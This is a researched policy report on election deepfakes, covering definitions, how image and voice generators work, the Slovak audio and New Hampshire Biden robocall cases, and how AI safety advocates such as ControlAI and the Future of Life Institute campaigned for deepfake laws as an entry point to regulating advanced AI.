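# Election Deepfakes as an Entry Point for AI Safety Advocacy

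## Election deepfakes and the people who campaigned about them

Election deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered images, voices and videos about candidates, officials or the vote that a reasonable person could mistake for real. They became a prominent political worry in 2023 and 2024, when image generators and voice-cloning tools reached the public just before an unusually large number of elections. Governments, companies and journalists warned about them, as did several organisations whose main worry is that far more capable AI could kill most of humanity or permanently escape human control. In 2024 these organisations campaigned for laws against deepfakes, and Connor Leahy, an AI researcher allied with them, said openly that he saw such laws as a first step towards controlling advanced AI.

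### What counts as a deepfake

Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US Senate committee in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024) that the word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who made sexual images of people without their consent in 2017. Farid applies the word to anything an AI system synthesises, including text. *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a campaign document from ControlAI, defines it much more narrowly, covering only non-consensual material and excluding satire, memes and parody.

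For elections, the useful definition lies somewhere in between. A deepfake is an image, voice or video that AI has generated or altered and that a reasonable person could mistake for real. This definition doesn't mention consent, because an election deepfake may show no real person, only an invented crowd or a burning polling station. Miotti and Wasil's *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy paper from ControlAI, includes the example of a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender to Russia.

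Synthetic media is the wider category of all AI-generated images, audio and video, whether deceptive or labelled. Farid gives the example of Jennifer Wexton, a congresswoman from Virginia who had lost her full voice to illness. She used an AI copy of it to address the House of Representatives about her illness.

A cheap fake is real footage that someone has cut, slowed down or relabeled to deceive viewers, without using AI. The Italian fact-checkers at Facta identified one, a clip of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni that appears in Indicator's *Misleading video turns Italy PM into unlikely anti-American icon*. Meloni had been challenging critics of her pro-Trump stance, but the edit made her seem to be defying Trump and seriously planning to close American bases and storm McDonald's.

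Election misinformation is false information about candidates, voting or results, however it was made and whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A man who tells his neighbour in good faith that the polls close at nine, when they close at eight, is spreading misinformation. The category is far older and larger than deepfakes, so a figure about one is of little use for understanding the other.

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated. Farid describes a family who sued after a fatal Tesla crash and cited a 2016 recording in which Elon Musk said the cars could already drive more safely than a person. Musk's lawyers responded that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected this argument, writing that it would let famous people say whatever they liked and then hide behind the possibility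 of a fake. The tactic works without a deepfake of the event in question, as long as the audience knows deepfakes exist, so loud warnings about them may help liars.

### How the generators work, and why they became cheap

The first convincing artificial faces came from generative adversarial networks, which train two programs against each other. A generator produces images, starting from random pixels, and a discriminator compares them with a large set of real faces to judge whether they are real. The generator uses this feedback to improve until the discriminator can no longer distinguish its images from real ones. The results look real, but the user has little control over the face or its surroundings.

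Diffusion models, the technique behind text-to-image generators, gave users that control. Engineers add noise to billions of captioned images until only noise remains, and train the model to reverse the process. Given only a sentence from the user, the trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it to produce an image of whatever the sentence describes, including a scene that never happened.

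To impersonate a particular person, the software also needs a sample of that person. Farid describes three common forms. A face swap replaces one person's face in a video with another's. A lip-sync fake takes real footage of someone talking and redraws the mouth to match a new soundtrack. An avatar animates a single photograph with someone else's movements. The soundtrack usually comes from voice cloning. A voice model learns how voices differ by training on recordings of many speakers. It then estimates traits such as one speaker's pitch, timbre and rhythm from a short sample, and reads any typed text in that voice. Any politician has hours of speech online, and Farid says 30 seconds can be enough.

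Deepfakes became easier to make because developers now do most of the work that forgers once did. Training a large model takes scarce expertise and a great deal of computing power, but running one takes far less, and a model that has already learned from billions of images needs very little material on its target. Farid notes that inserting someone into a sexual image once required thousands of pictures of that person and now requires one. The US Department of Defense, quoted by Miotti and Wasil, wrote in 2023 that a sophisticated fake used to take a professional days or weeks, and that people with little or no technical skill could now make one in a fraction of the time.

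The spread of image generators also depended on how companies released them. Google at first kept its generator to itself. OpenAI let in a few thousand users and blocked prompts that asked for nudity, violence or identifiable people. In 2022, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. By Farid's account, it had no guardrails, and this made Google and OpenAI's caution largely irrelevant. Miotti and Wasil also point out that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it.

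By November 2024, Farid was reporting that people did no better than chance at telling AI faces from real ones. In a test with cloned voices, listeners mistook the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. These are strong results about perception, but they don't show whether a fake that fools people also changes how they vote.

### The AI safety advocates

In this report, AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that such AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Advocates argue that it is reckless to build a system that is better than humans at science, business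 and politics, because nobody knows how to control one. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun disagree, and expect that even a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself.

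The advocates want developer obligations, which are legal duties on those who build AI models, as distinct from duties on users, campaigns or platforms. In their view, rules for users come too late. A court can punish a person who misuses a model, but there is no such person to punish when a system acts outside anyone's control, and some harms are too large to compensate afterwards. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, took the opposite view when critics worried about abuse of Stable Diffusion. He said it was up to the people who operated the technology whether they did so ethically and legally.

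ControlAI is a small non-profit, founded and run by Andrea Miotti, that operates in Britain and the United States. Its staff draft bills, make videos and lobby politicians because, according to ControlAI's *About Us*, building superintelligence would risk human extinction. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) says the team had fewer than 15 people and had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. The deepfakes campaign belongs to an earlier phase. ControlAI now declines to support policies that do not address the extinction risk from superintelligence, and a campaign against deepfakes would probably not meet that requirement.

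The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is older and much richer. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in 2014, and it also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. FLI writes on its *About us* page that badly managed technologies could push humanity "to the brink of extinction". It is best known for a March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. FLI also funded the Political Deepfakes Incident Database at Purdue University, according to Purdue's *Future of Life Institute* page, so it has a stake in the evidence about deepfakes as well as in the campaign.

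Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started the company Conjecture in London to do alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Conjecture (2022) announced that the company would sell products to pay for this research. Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a collective that Leahy had co-founded and that released some of the first large open language models. However, Leahy later demanded legal liability for people who put dangerous models on the internet. He advised ControlAI while running Conjecture, and became ControlAI's US director in 2026 as Conjecture wound down. His 2024 statements about strategy are therefore good evidence of how people around ControlAI were thinking, but weaker evidence about FLI.

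### Opponents of deepfakes with other reasons

Most people who joined AI safety advocates in campaigning against deepfakes had more immediate concerns. By late February 2024, more than 850 people had signed an open letter on deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). The drafters noted in the text that not all signers would have the same reasons for signing.

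For women's rights groups, the issue was sexual abuse. The National Organization for Women (2024) held a media event on deepfakes, with FLI's director of US policy on the panel, and spoke of imagery that people use to harass, extort and humiliate women. Groups that work with survivors had been asking for legislation since before image generators existed. In 2025 ARI, an AI policy group, published a coalition letter to Congress that opens with the victims of authentic intimate images, who had "waited years" for basic protection.

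Actors were concerned about their livelihoods. Their American union, SAG-AFTRA, calls voice and likeness the "two most necessary tools" its members use to make a living. The union supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of themselves. OpenAI also supports the bill, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, so people can oppose deepfakes without opposing the companies that build AI models.

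Election-integrity groups focus on whether citizens get accurate information about candidates and polling places, and whether they accept the count. A crude fake can matter as much to them as a deepfake. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that trains people to use video as evidence, took a similar view. As its title suggests, WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* was calmer than much of what others published about 2024. It asked for help for journalists and fact-checkers, realistic threat models from around the world, and attention to the gender-based violence and bullying already under way.

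### Deepfakes as an entry point

An entry point is a concern people already hold, which advocates take up first to win support for measures against a larger risk. Leahy described this approach in a January 2024 TIME interview, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. He thought humanity might have one, two or five years before it lost control of AI, and doubted that it had ten. He proposed liability for anyone who develops, distributes or hosts a system that can produce deepfakes. "We can start with just deepfakes, because this is a very politically popular position," he said.

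He was right that restrictions were popular. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Against Deepfakes* cited a Pew survey in which 77% of Americans favoured them, and ControlAI cited 86% support for a ban in Britain. The strategy did not begin with elections, and TIME's account of it focused on sexual images of women and girls. ControlAI added elections at the end of that month, when it wrote that half the world's population faced elections in 2024 and that deepfakes were a growing threat to democratic processes. This was a forecast, since the growth rates that both groups quoted, over 400% for sexual deepfakes and 3,000% for deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023, did not measure anything about elections.

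The strategy was meant to win allies. Few politicians in early 2024 wanted to be the first to talk about extinction, but many would meet a delegation that included actors and women's organisations. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists among the group's achievements a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". These allies had joined for their own reasons, so they might not stay for the larger cause of AI safety.

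The campaign was also meant to set a legal precedent. Leahy compared deepfakes with child sexual abuse material, where the law covers people who produce, distribute and host it as well as those who consume it. Once a legislature accepts that developers are responsible for what strangers do with their models, it can extend that principle to worse harms. But no deepfake law would produce Leahy's own remedy for AGI, an international treaty capping the computing power that anyone may use for a single AI experiment. The deepfake supply chain runs from model developers, through model and compute providers, to the people who make and spread a fake. Miotti and Wasil proposed that the companies in this chain that rent out computing power should have to check who their customers are and what they do with it. This duty is closer to Leahy's remedy, because a government would need much the same information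 to enforce a cap.

Using election deepfakes as an entry point also links the two causes in the public mind, which can work against the advocates. Deepfakes did appear in the elections from 2024 to 2026, but they did much less harm than the gravest predictions. People who remember a warning that proved false or exaggerated may trust the next one from the same source less. Whether the gap between predicted and actual harm damaged the larger claims about catastrophic AI risk depends on how much of the prediction came from AI safety advocates rather than from governments, companies, the press and the World Economic Forum.

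## What was predicted for the elections of 2024, and by whom

Warnings about AI and the 2024 elections made at least four claims. One was that fakes would be numerous, and another was that they would change who won. Some people expected fakes to erode trust, so that voters would doubt genuine recordings and honest counts. Many others said only that fakes could do serious harm unless someone acted, usually by passing a law, labelling AI content or tightening a company's rules. Counting fakes can show whether they were numerous, but not whether they changed any votes. The last warning is very hard to refute, because the person who gave it can credit the precautions if no serious harm occurs.

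### From GPT-2 to Davos

These warnings had a precedent in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company foresaw misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and automated spam. It wrote that such models, together with earlier progress on synthetic images, audio and video, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper, and that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online. The announcement didn't mention elections. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision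 was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and gave the full model to selected research partners. Researchers at one partner, Cornell University, found that readers took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles, according to MIT Technology Review. In November 2019 OpenAI published the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Verge's headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), was much blunter than OpenAI's original announcement. The episode could mean either that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger or that the delay had given people time to prepare. The lack of misuse doesn't show which is right, because the general public had only the smaller versions until November.

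The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, followed in March 2023. It asked, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" Its other questions were about automating jobs, building minds that might replace humans, and losing control of civilisation. The letter raised concern about the quantity of false material, but it named no election and forecast no result. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton went further that May, when he had just left Google and was warning of catastrophic AI risk. He told the New York Times that fakes would flood the internet and that ordinary people would no longer know what was true.

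Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, read aloud by a software clone of his voice. Senator Josh Hawley then asked about research in which language models predicted people's survey answers, and whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern, because an election was coming the next year and the models were improving.

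Altman had in mind "interactive disinformation", in which a chatbot persuades one person at a time. With a deepfake, everyone sees or hears the same forgery. He expected people to adapt, as they had learned to distrust photoshopped images, but thought this would be much harder. He asked for disclosure rules, responsible companies and public education. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman added that false information must also reach people before it can cause significant harm. Critics of the election warnings soon made the same point.

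Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, gave the harsher warning that day. He told the senators that the new systems would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", that outsiders would use them to affect American elections, and that democracy was under threat. He also worried about the liar's dividend. A prominent lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to claim that plaintiffs' legitimate evidence was made up. Marcus thought artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, so his warnings did not depend on a belief in imminent superintelligence.

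Surveys taken that autumn showed that the worry was common. AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-term risks from AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked how much concern various harms deserved, and 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes. No other harm on the list scored higher. The question was about the next thirty years, not a particular election. In an AP-NORC poll about the 2024 campaign, 58% of American adults expected AI tools to increase the spread of false and misleading information, while a third expected little difference.

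On 10 January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, published its yearly ranking of global risks. It had surveyed more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders the previous September, according to its press release, *Global Risks 2024* (2024). They ranked misinformation and disinformation first among the risks of the next two years. This category covered false information from any source, with or without AI. Respondents rated how severe the impact would be on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average for this category was 4.7.

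For *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the World Economic Forum separately asked which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024 itself. AI-generated misinformation came second with 53%, behind extreme weather with 66%. Journalists sometimes merged the two results. CNBC Africa reported that concern about AI "disrupting outcomes" of elections had topped the list of the biggest risks for 2024.

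The Forum itself said that close to three billion people would vote over two years and that misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". If voters doubted a new government's legitimacy, it said, the result could be unrest, violence and terrorism, and in extreme cases the collapse of the state. Nearly every verb in the passage is a "may" or a "could", so it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. The Forum had also asked business executives about the biggest threats to their own countries. They ranked misinformation first in India, sixth in the United States, eleventh in Britain and twenty-second in South Africa. The risk experts, who had put misinformation at the top, ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over the two-year period, so a general fear of advanced AI did not explain their choice.

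### The Slovak audio

By the time the Forum published, Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023 already had a reputation as the first that a deepfake had decided. Two days before the vote, at the start of a 48-hour ban on reporting and commenting on the election, a clip of just over two minutes appeared on Telegram. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová, with audio of a fabricated conversation in which he seemed to tell her how he had bought votes in Roma villages.

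Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the clip for the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak. The file's metadata indicated that someone had made it that morning, shortly after ten. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted it at 12:05 p.m., forwarding it from a private account called "Gabika Ha". The clip has not been traced further back. Nobody has established what it cost or exactly how its maker produced it. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who confirmed that it was fake, could not tell whether the maker had used AI to dub an existing recording or generated the audio from a trained voice model. The sound was so poor that the maker had added subtitles.

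Harabin's post drew about 13,000 views. The clip drew far more on Facebook, where Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it to two accounts that afternoon and got roughly 50,000 views. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, put the total at more than 100,000. That is a large number for a small country, but one person can account for several views, and some viewers will have known the clip was fake.

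People rebutted the clip despite the ban on election coverage. According to the timeline in the International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*, Tódová's newspaper called the clip a hoax within an hour of Marček's first post. The police warned about manipulated recordings 43 minutes later, and AFP published a full analysis that evening. Facebook labelled the clip as false but left Marček's copy up. Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) points out that the policy on manipulated media at Meta, Facebook's parent company, covered only video at the time.

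Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with almost 23% of the vote to just under 18% for Progressive Slovakia. In November, The Dial published *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) with a subheading that said a digitally altered video had "swung" the vote. Part of the argument was that exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. But exit pollsters interview people who have already voted, and by then the clip had been circulating for two days, so a gap between the exit polls and the count is evidence of a polling error and can't show that the clip changed anyone's mind before they voted.

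De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that the error arose because many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them. They also list reasons why his message found an audience without help from AI: pro-Kremlin websites had been active for over a decade, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half already believed stories about election manipulation. But they were commenting on the context and did not measure the clip's effect, and neither did those who argue that the clip mattered. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, argues that the audio played a key role in bringing out disenchanted voters, but describes its own analysis as speculative for lack of data. To measure the effect, researchers would have needed to know who heard the clip and how those people had meant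 to vote.

The legal response was slow. On 9 January 2024 a Slovak prosecutor declined to investigate the clip. Prosecutors later took up the case, and Tódová testified on 6 March, but the clip's maker remained unknown.

### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

Investigators know far more about the other standard example. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November and said that voting that Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump.

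Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had done some work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, was behind the call and said he had acted alone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, reconstructed the operation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. On Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, the New Orleans magician Paul Carpenter, who made the audio on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and returned two versions within an hour and a half. Kramer paid him $150. Carpenter said the work took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*.

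Kramer also falsified the caller ID. He chose a number belonging to the family of a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. He told investigators that people were more likely to answer a New Hampshire number. A calling company placed 9,581 calls that evening, though fewer people must have listened to the message.

The authorities reacted faster than in Slovakia, with mixed results:

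| Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FCC ruling, February 2024 | AI-generated voices fall under the existing limits on robocalls |
| FCC and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, August 2024 | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million |
| FCC and Kramer, September 2024 | $6 million fine, which Kramer refused to pay |
| New Hampshire criminal trial, June 2025 | A jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 charges |
| Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | $7,500 for each voter and a nationwide ban on similar calls |

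The $6 million fine was for the false caller ID. The law doesn't depend on what a call contains, so Kramer would have been equally liable if he had hired a human impressionist. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reported the settlement with Lingo.

In the criminal case, Kramer admitted making the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in the primary. The jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonation, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. In the civil case, however, the court found violations of the Voting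 Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state laws, according to the League of Women Voters' summary of the judgment. In December 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer planned to defy that order too.

According to Fortune (2024), Kramer denied that he had kept anyone from voting and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Kramer had an obvious interest in saying so, and the wide margin doesn't show how many people stayed home, though it does mean the call didn't change the winner. Kramer also told Ramer (2024), a reporter for the Associated Press, that he had wanted to send a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. If that is true, he intended the best-known election deepfake in the United States as a warning about deepfakes.

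### Which claims came from safety advocates

The table sorts the main warnings by what each speaker claimed.

| Claim | AI safety advocates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes would be numerous | FLI's letter; Hinton | OpenAI on falling costs (2019); World Economic Forum; 58% of American adults |
| Fakes would change results | None in FLI's letter | Marcus, who said outsiders would affect elections; The Dial on Slovakia, after the vote |
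| Fakes would erode trust | Hinton | Marcus; World Economic Forum |
| Fakes could do harm unless someone acted | FLI's letter; ControlAI | OpenAI (2019); Altman |

ControlAI warned about elections only days after the New Hampshire calls, describing a danger without predicting that it would change a result. FLI and ControlAI cited possible harm mainly to argue for new rules. Marcus, the Forum and the press made the boldest statements about elections, though some of those about Slovakia were judgments about a vote that had already happened.

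The division is less clear than a table makes it look. Marcus had signed FLI's letter, and Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction two weeks after his Senate testimony. A newspaper reader in 2023 would have seen the same few names in articles about fake videos and in articles about human extinction, and would have had little reason to track who had said exactly what.

### The people who disagreed at the time

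Some researchers thought the warnings were wrong even before the 2024 elections. In 2023, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that disinformation had always been easy to make, and that the difficult part was getting people to see it and believe it. They thought better generators would do little to help with that, so they doubted that the new models would bring the feared wave of successful disinformation.

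In October 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier called fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown. They accepted that AI could make false content more plentiful, polished and personalized, but predicted modest effects because most people get their news from mainstream sources and would rarely come across such content. Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the outsized effects others had predicted for 2024 did not occur.

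De Nadal and Jančárik also rejected the story that a deepfake had decided the Slovak election, but they still thought this reasoning was too optimistic. They argued that studies finding low exposure to misinformation tend to cover a limited range of countries and miss what circulates in encrypted messaging apps. The optimists' reasoning fit Slovakia poorly, because so few people there trusted the news and because politicians shared the fake themselves.

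## How AI safety groups campaigned on deepfakes

AI safety advocates ran three overlapping campaigns against deepfakes between December 2023 and the summer of 2024. ControlAI lobbied British politicians, FLI assembled a coalition called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised an open letter. All three wanted laws that would hold AI developers responsible for deepfakes made with their models. Most of their documents mention elections, but usually in a sentence or less.

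### From extinction to deepfakes

In October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety, ControlAI talked mostly about catastrophe. Its list of press coverage for that month includes a story in The Sun headlined "AGENT OF DOOM", about a technology boss who saw a 25% chance that AI would destroy civilisation. In November and December the group campaigned against exempting foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, from the EU's AI Act. From January 2024 the listed coverage is mostly about deepfakes, beginning with an appearance by Miotti on Talk TV.

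A poll from that October helps explain why deepfakes were an attractive next subject. YouGov asked British adults about a range of AI policies for ControlAI, which published the results in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). A ban on deepfakes had 86% support, ahead of liability for technology companies (79%) and a global AI watchdog (78%). Only 60% thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI, and 57% wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The most popular measure was therefore the furthest from ControlAI's main worry, and the group classed deepfakes as "short-term, non-existential risks". ControlAI began its next campaign within two months, though it never wrote that the poll decided the subject.

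### What Leahy told TIME

Leahy proposed deepfakes as an entry point in his interview with TIME, shortly before he spoke about them at a fringe event in Davos on 17 January 2024. He expected that making developers liable for deepfakes would help with artificial general intelligence, which he saw as another problem "of this shape". In both cases, in his view, a few people build and release a system that a very large number can use, and punishing the end user does too little. He added that people who profit from deepfakes are the ones pushing for laws aimed only at users.

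The interviewer asked how a court could connect a victim's injury to a particular developer, since an image often carries no sign of which system produced it. Leahy answered that the law did not have to catch every case. He argued that a researcher who builds a better deepfake system currently risks nothing by posting it online, and that even a modest chance of prosecution would change that decision. Such deterrence should work on identifiable companies with assets, but it would work less well on anonymous programmers and not at all after a catastrophe that left no courts. Leahy seems to have seen this last problem, since his remedy for AGI, the cap on computing power, would apply in advance. He called both proposals "first steps" and said neither was a long-term solution.

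He also feared that politicians would pass laws with only symbolic value. By that standard, a law that banned making or sharing deepfakes but put no obligations on developers would have been a failure, however popular it was. Elections did not come up in the interview.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI published its main campaign text two weeks later, on 31 January. The group asked governments to make creating and spreading deepfakes a crime and to let victims sue for damages. Developers would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models from generating sexual deepfakes or fraudulent content, that users could not easily bypass those safeguards, and that the training data contained no illegal material. Companies that give the public access to a model would have to try to detect and block attempts to make deepfakes. In a separate policy summary, ControlAI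 proposed extending liability to companies that rent out computing power, an idea that Miotti and Wasil set out in detail in their policy paper.

The text that politicians endorsed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, was much shorter. It consists of a definition and a few sentences, including a call to hold "those that produce deepfake technology" to account. ControlAI reports that 64 British legislators publicly backed its policy, though the statement lists 63: 41 members of the House of Commons, 11 of the House of Lords, and 11 of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Their politics ranged unusually widely, from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Miriam Cates on the Conservative right. Still, 41 MPs is about 6% of the Commons, and agreeing that developers should be accountable commits an MP to much less than voting to impose a particular duty on them.

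ControlAI had also prepared an amendment and a complete bill, and asked sympathetic MPs to introduce them. Its list of achievements includes these drafts but no enacted law. The list also includes a motion in the Scottish Parliament "in support of ControlAI by name". Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member who had signed the statement, lodged it on 29 February. The motion, *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024), backed the campaign's goals and asked the UK government to consider stronger controls on the production of deepfakes. Any member can lodge a motion, so this one is evidence of Stewart's support, not of a decision by the Parliament.

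In April the British government announced it would crack down on creating sexual deepfakes. ControlAI included the announcement in its press coverage but did not claim it as an achievement. That was probably right, since women's organisations had been asking for such a law for much longer.

### The coalition and the open letter

FLI writes that it launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024, and ControlAI writes that it "spearheaded" the coalition. A few members worked mainly on AI, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Encode Justice, a student movement. Most worked mainly on other issues. They included SAG-AFTRA, groups that work for women or girls (such as the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the Women's Media Center and Plan International), a Christian organisation and an alliance against online crime.

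FLI supplied much of the legal analysis. On 22 February it published a paper on how European countries could use an EU directive on violence against women to make companies criminally liable for pornographic deepfakes. In May it compared the deepfake bills then before the US Congress, judging them by whether they held the developers of the underlying models accountable, and suggested amendments.

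Some allies did take up that demand. *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024), an FLI press release from 2 August, quotes the singer Annie Lennox, who wanted the companies behind the models held responsible for sexual deepfakes, along with the people who make and share them. Lennox came to the issue as the founder of a charity for women and girls. If the strategy was to get people with no interest in superintelligence to ask for developer liability, this was a small success.

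Critch's open letter appeared on 21 February under the title ControlAI had used three weeks earlier, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. Its definition of a deepfake was also close to ControlAI's, but it covered "grossly misleading" fakes as well as non-consensual ones, which brought in election fakes that show no real person. The letter had three demands:

1. Make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even when the children are fictional.
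2. Set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps to spread them.
3. Require software developers and distributors to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if their precautions are too easy to circumvent.

The press release, which VKTR published as *More than 300 international experts release open letter*, listed among the signatories Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal Facebook documents. Anna Tong of Reuters counted more than 400 signatories on the first morning, including two former presidents of Estonia and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The total eventually reached 1,655.

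The organisers belonged to a small circle, so the three campaigns are better understood as one effort than as three groups independently reaching the same conclusion. Verdict reports that the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, supported the letter. FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds the company that runs the website where the letter appeared, and Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* lists him as a signatory.

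### Where the 400% and the 3,000% came from

All three campaigns said that between 2022 and 2023 sexual deepfakes had risen by 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000%.

Critch's letter attributes the first figure to a report that also found that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and 99% of the people targeted in them were women. Those numbers match the *2023 State of Deepfakes* by Home Security Heroes, a website about identity fraud protection. The website's analysts studied 95,820 videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites, according to *Generative AI fueling spread of deepfake pornography across the internet* (Hurst, 2023).

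A second count from the same year gives a much lower growth rate. WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported an independent researcher's count of videos uploaded to 35 websites: 73,000 in all of 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023. At that pace, the 2023 total would have been about 151,000, which is roughly double the 2022 total, while a 400% increase would have meant five times as many.

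But the same researcher found at least 244,625 videos in total, over two and a half times as many as Home Security Heroes had studied. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study of the largest such forum, found 43,000 videos there in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. That is close to WIRED's figure of 44,000 for each of the two biggest sites. So the campaigners probably exaggerated how fast the problem was growing and understated how big it already was. WIRED's source was anonymous, so the method is hard to check, and the count left out still images, social media and private messages. The "undressing" apps that schoolchildren were using on classmates mostly produce still images, so neither count covers much of their output.

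The letter's other growth figure, a 550% rise in all deepfakes from 2019 to 2023, is even weaker. A company called Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving*. The 2023 count of 95,820 is 553% higher, so the figure almost certainly comes from comparing two different companies' counts. Any difference in where the two companies looked would show up as growth. Some journalists added further errors. Verdict mixed up two of the letter's statistics when it reported that the creation of deepfakes in general had risen by 400% between 2019 and 2023.

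The 3,000% figure comes from Onfido (2023), a company that checks identities online for banks and other businesses. A new customer typically photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or short video, and a fraudster may submit a deepfake instead. Onfido found 31 times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in 2022, an increase of 3,000%. It analysed a year of its own clients' data and adjusted for changes in the mix of clients and industries. It published the result in a press release that also introduced its new Fraud Lab, which generates artificial attacks to train its detection software.

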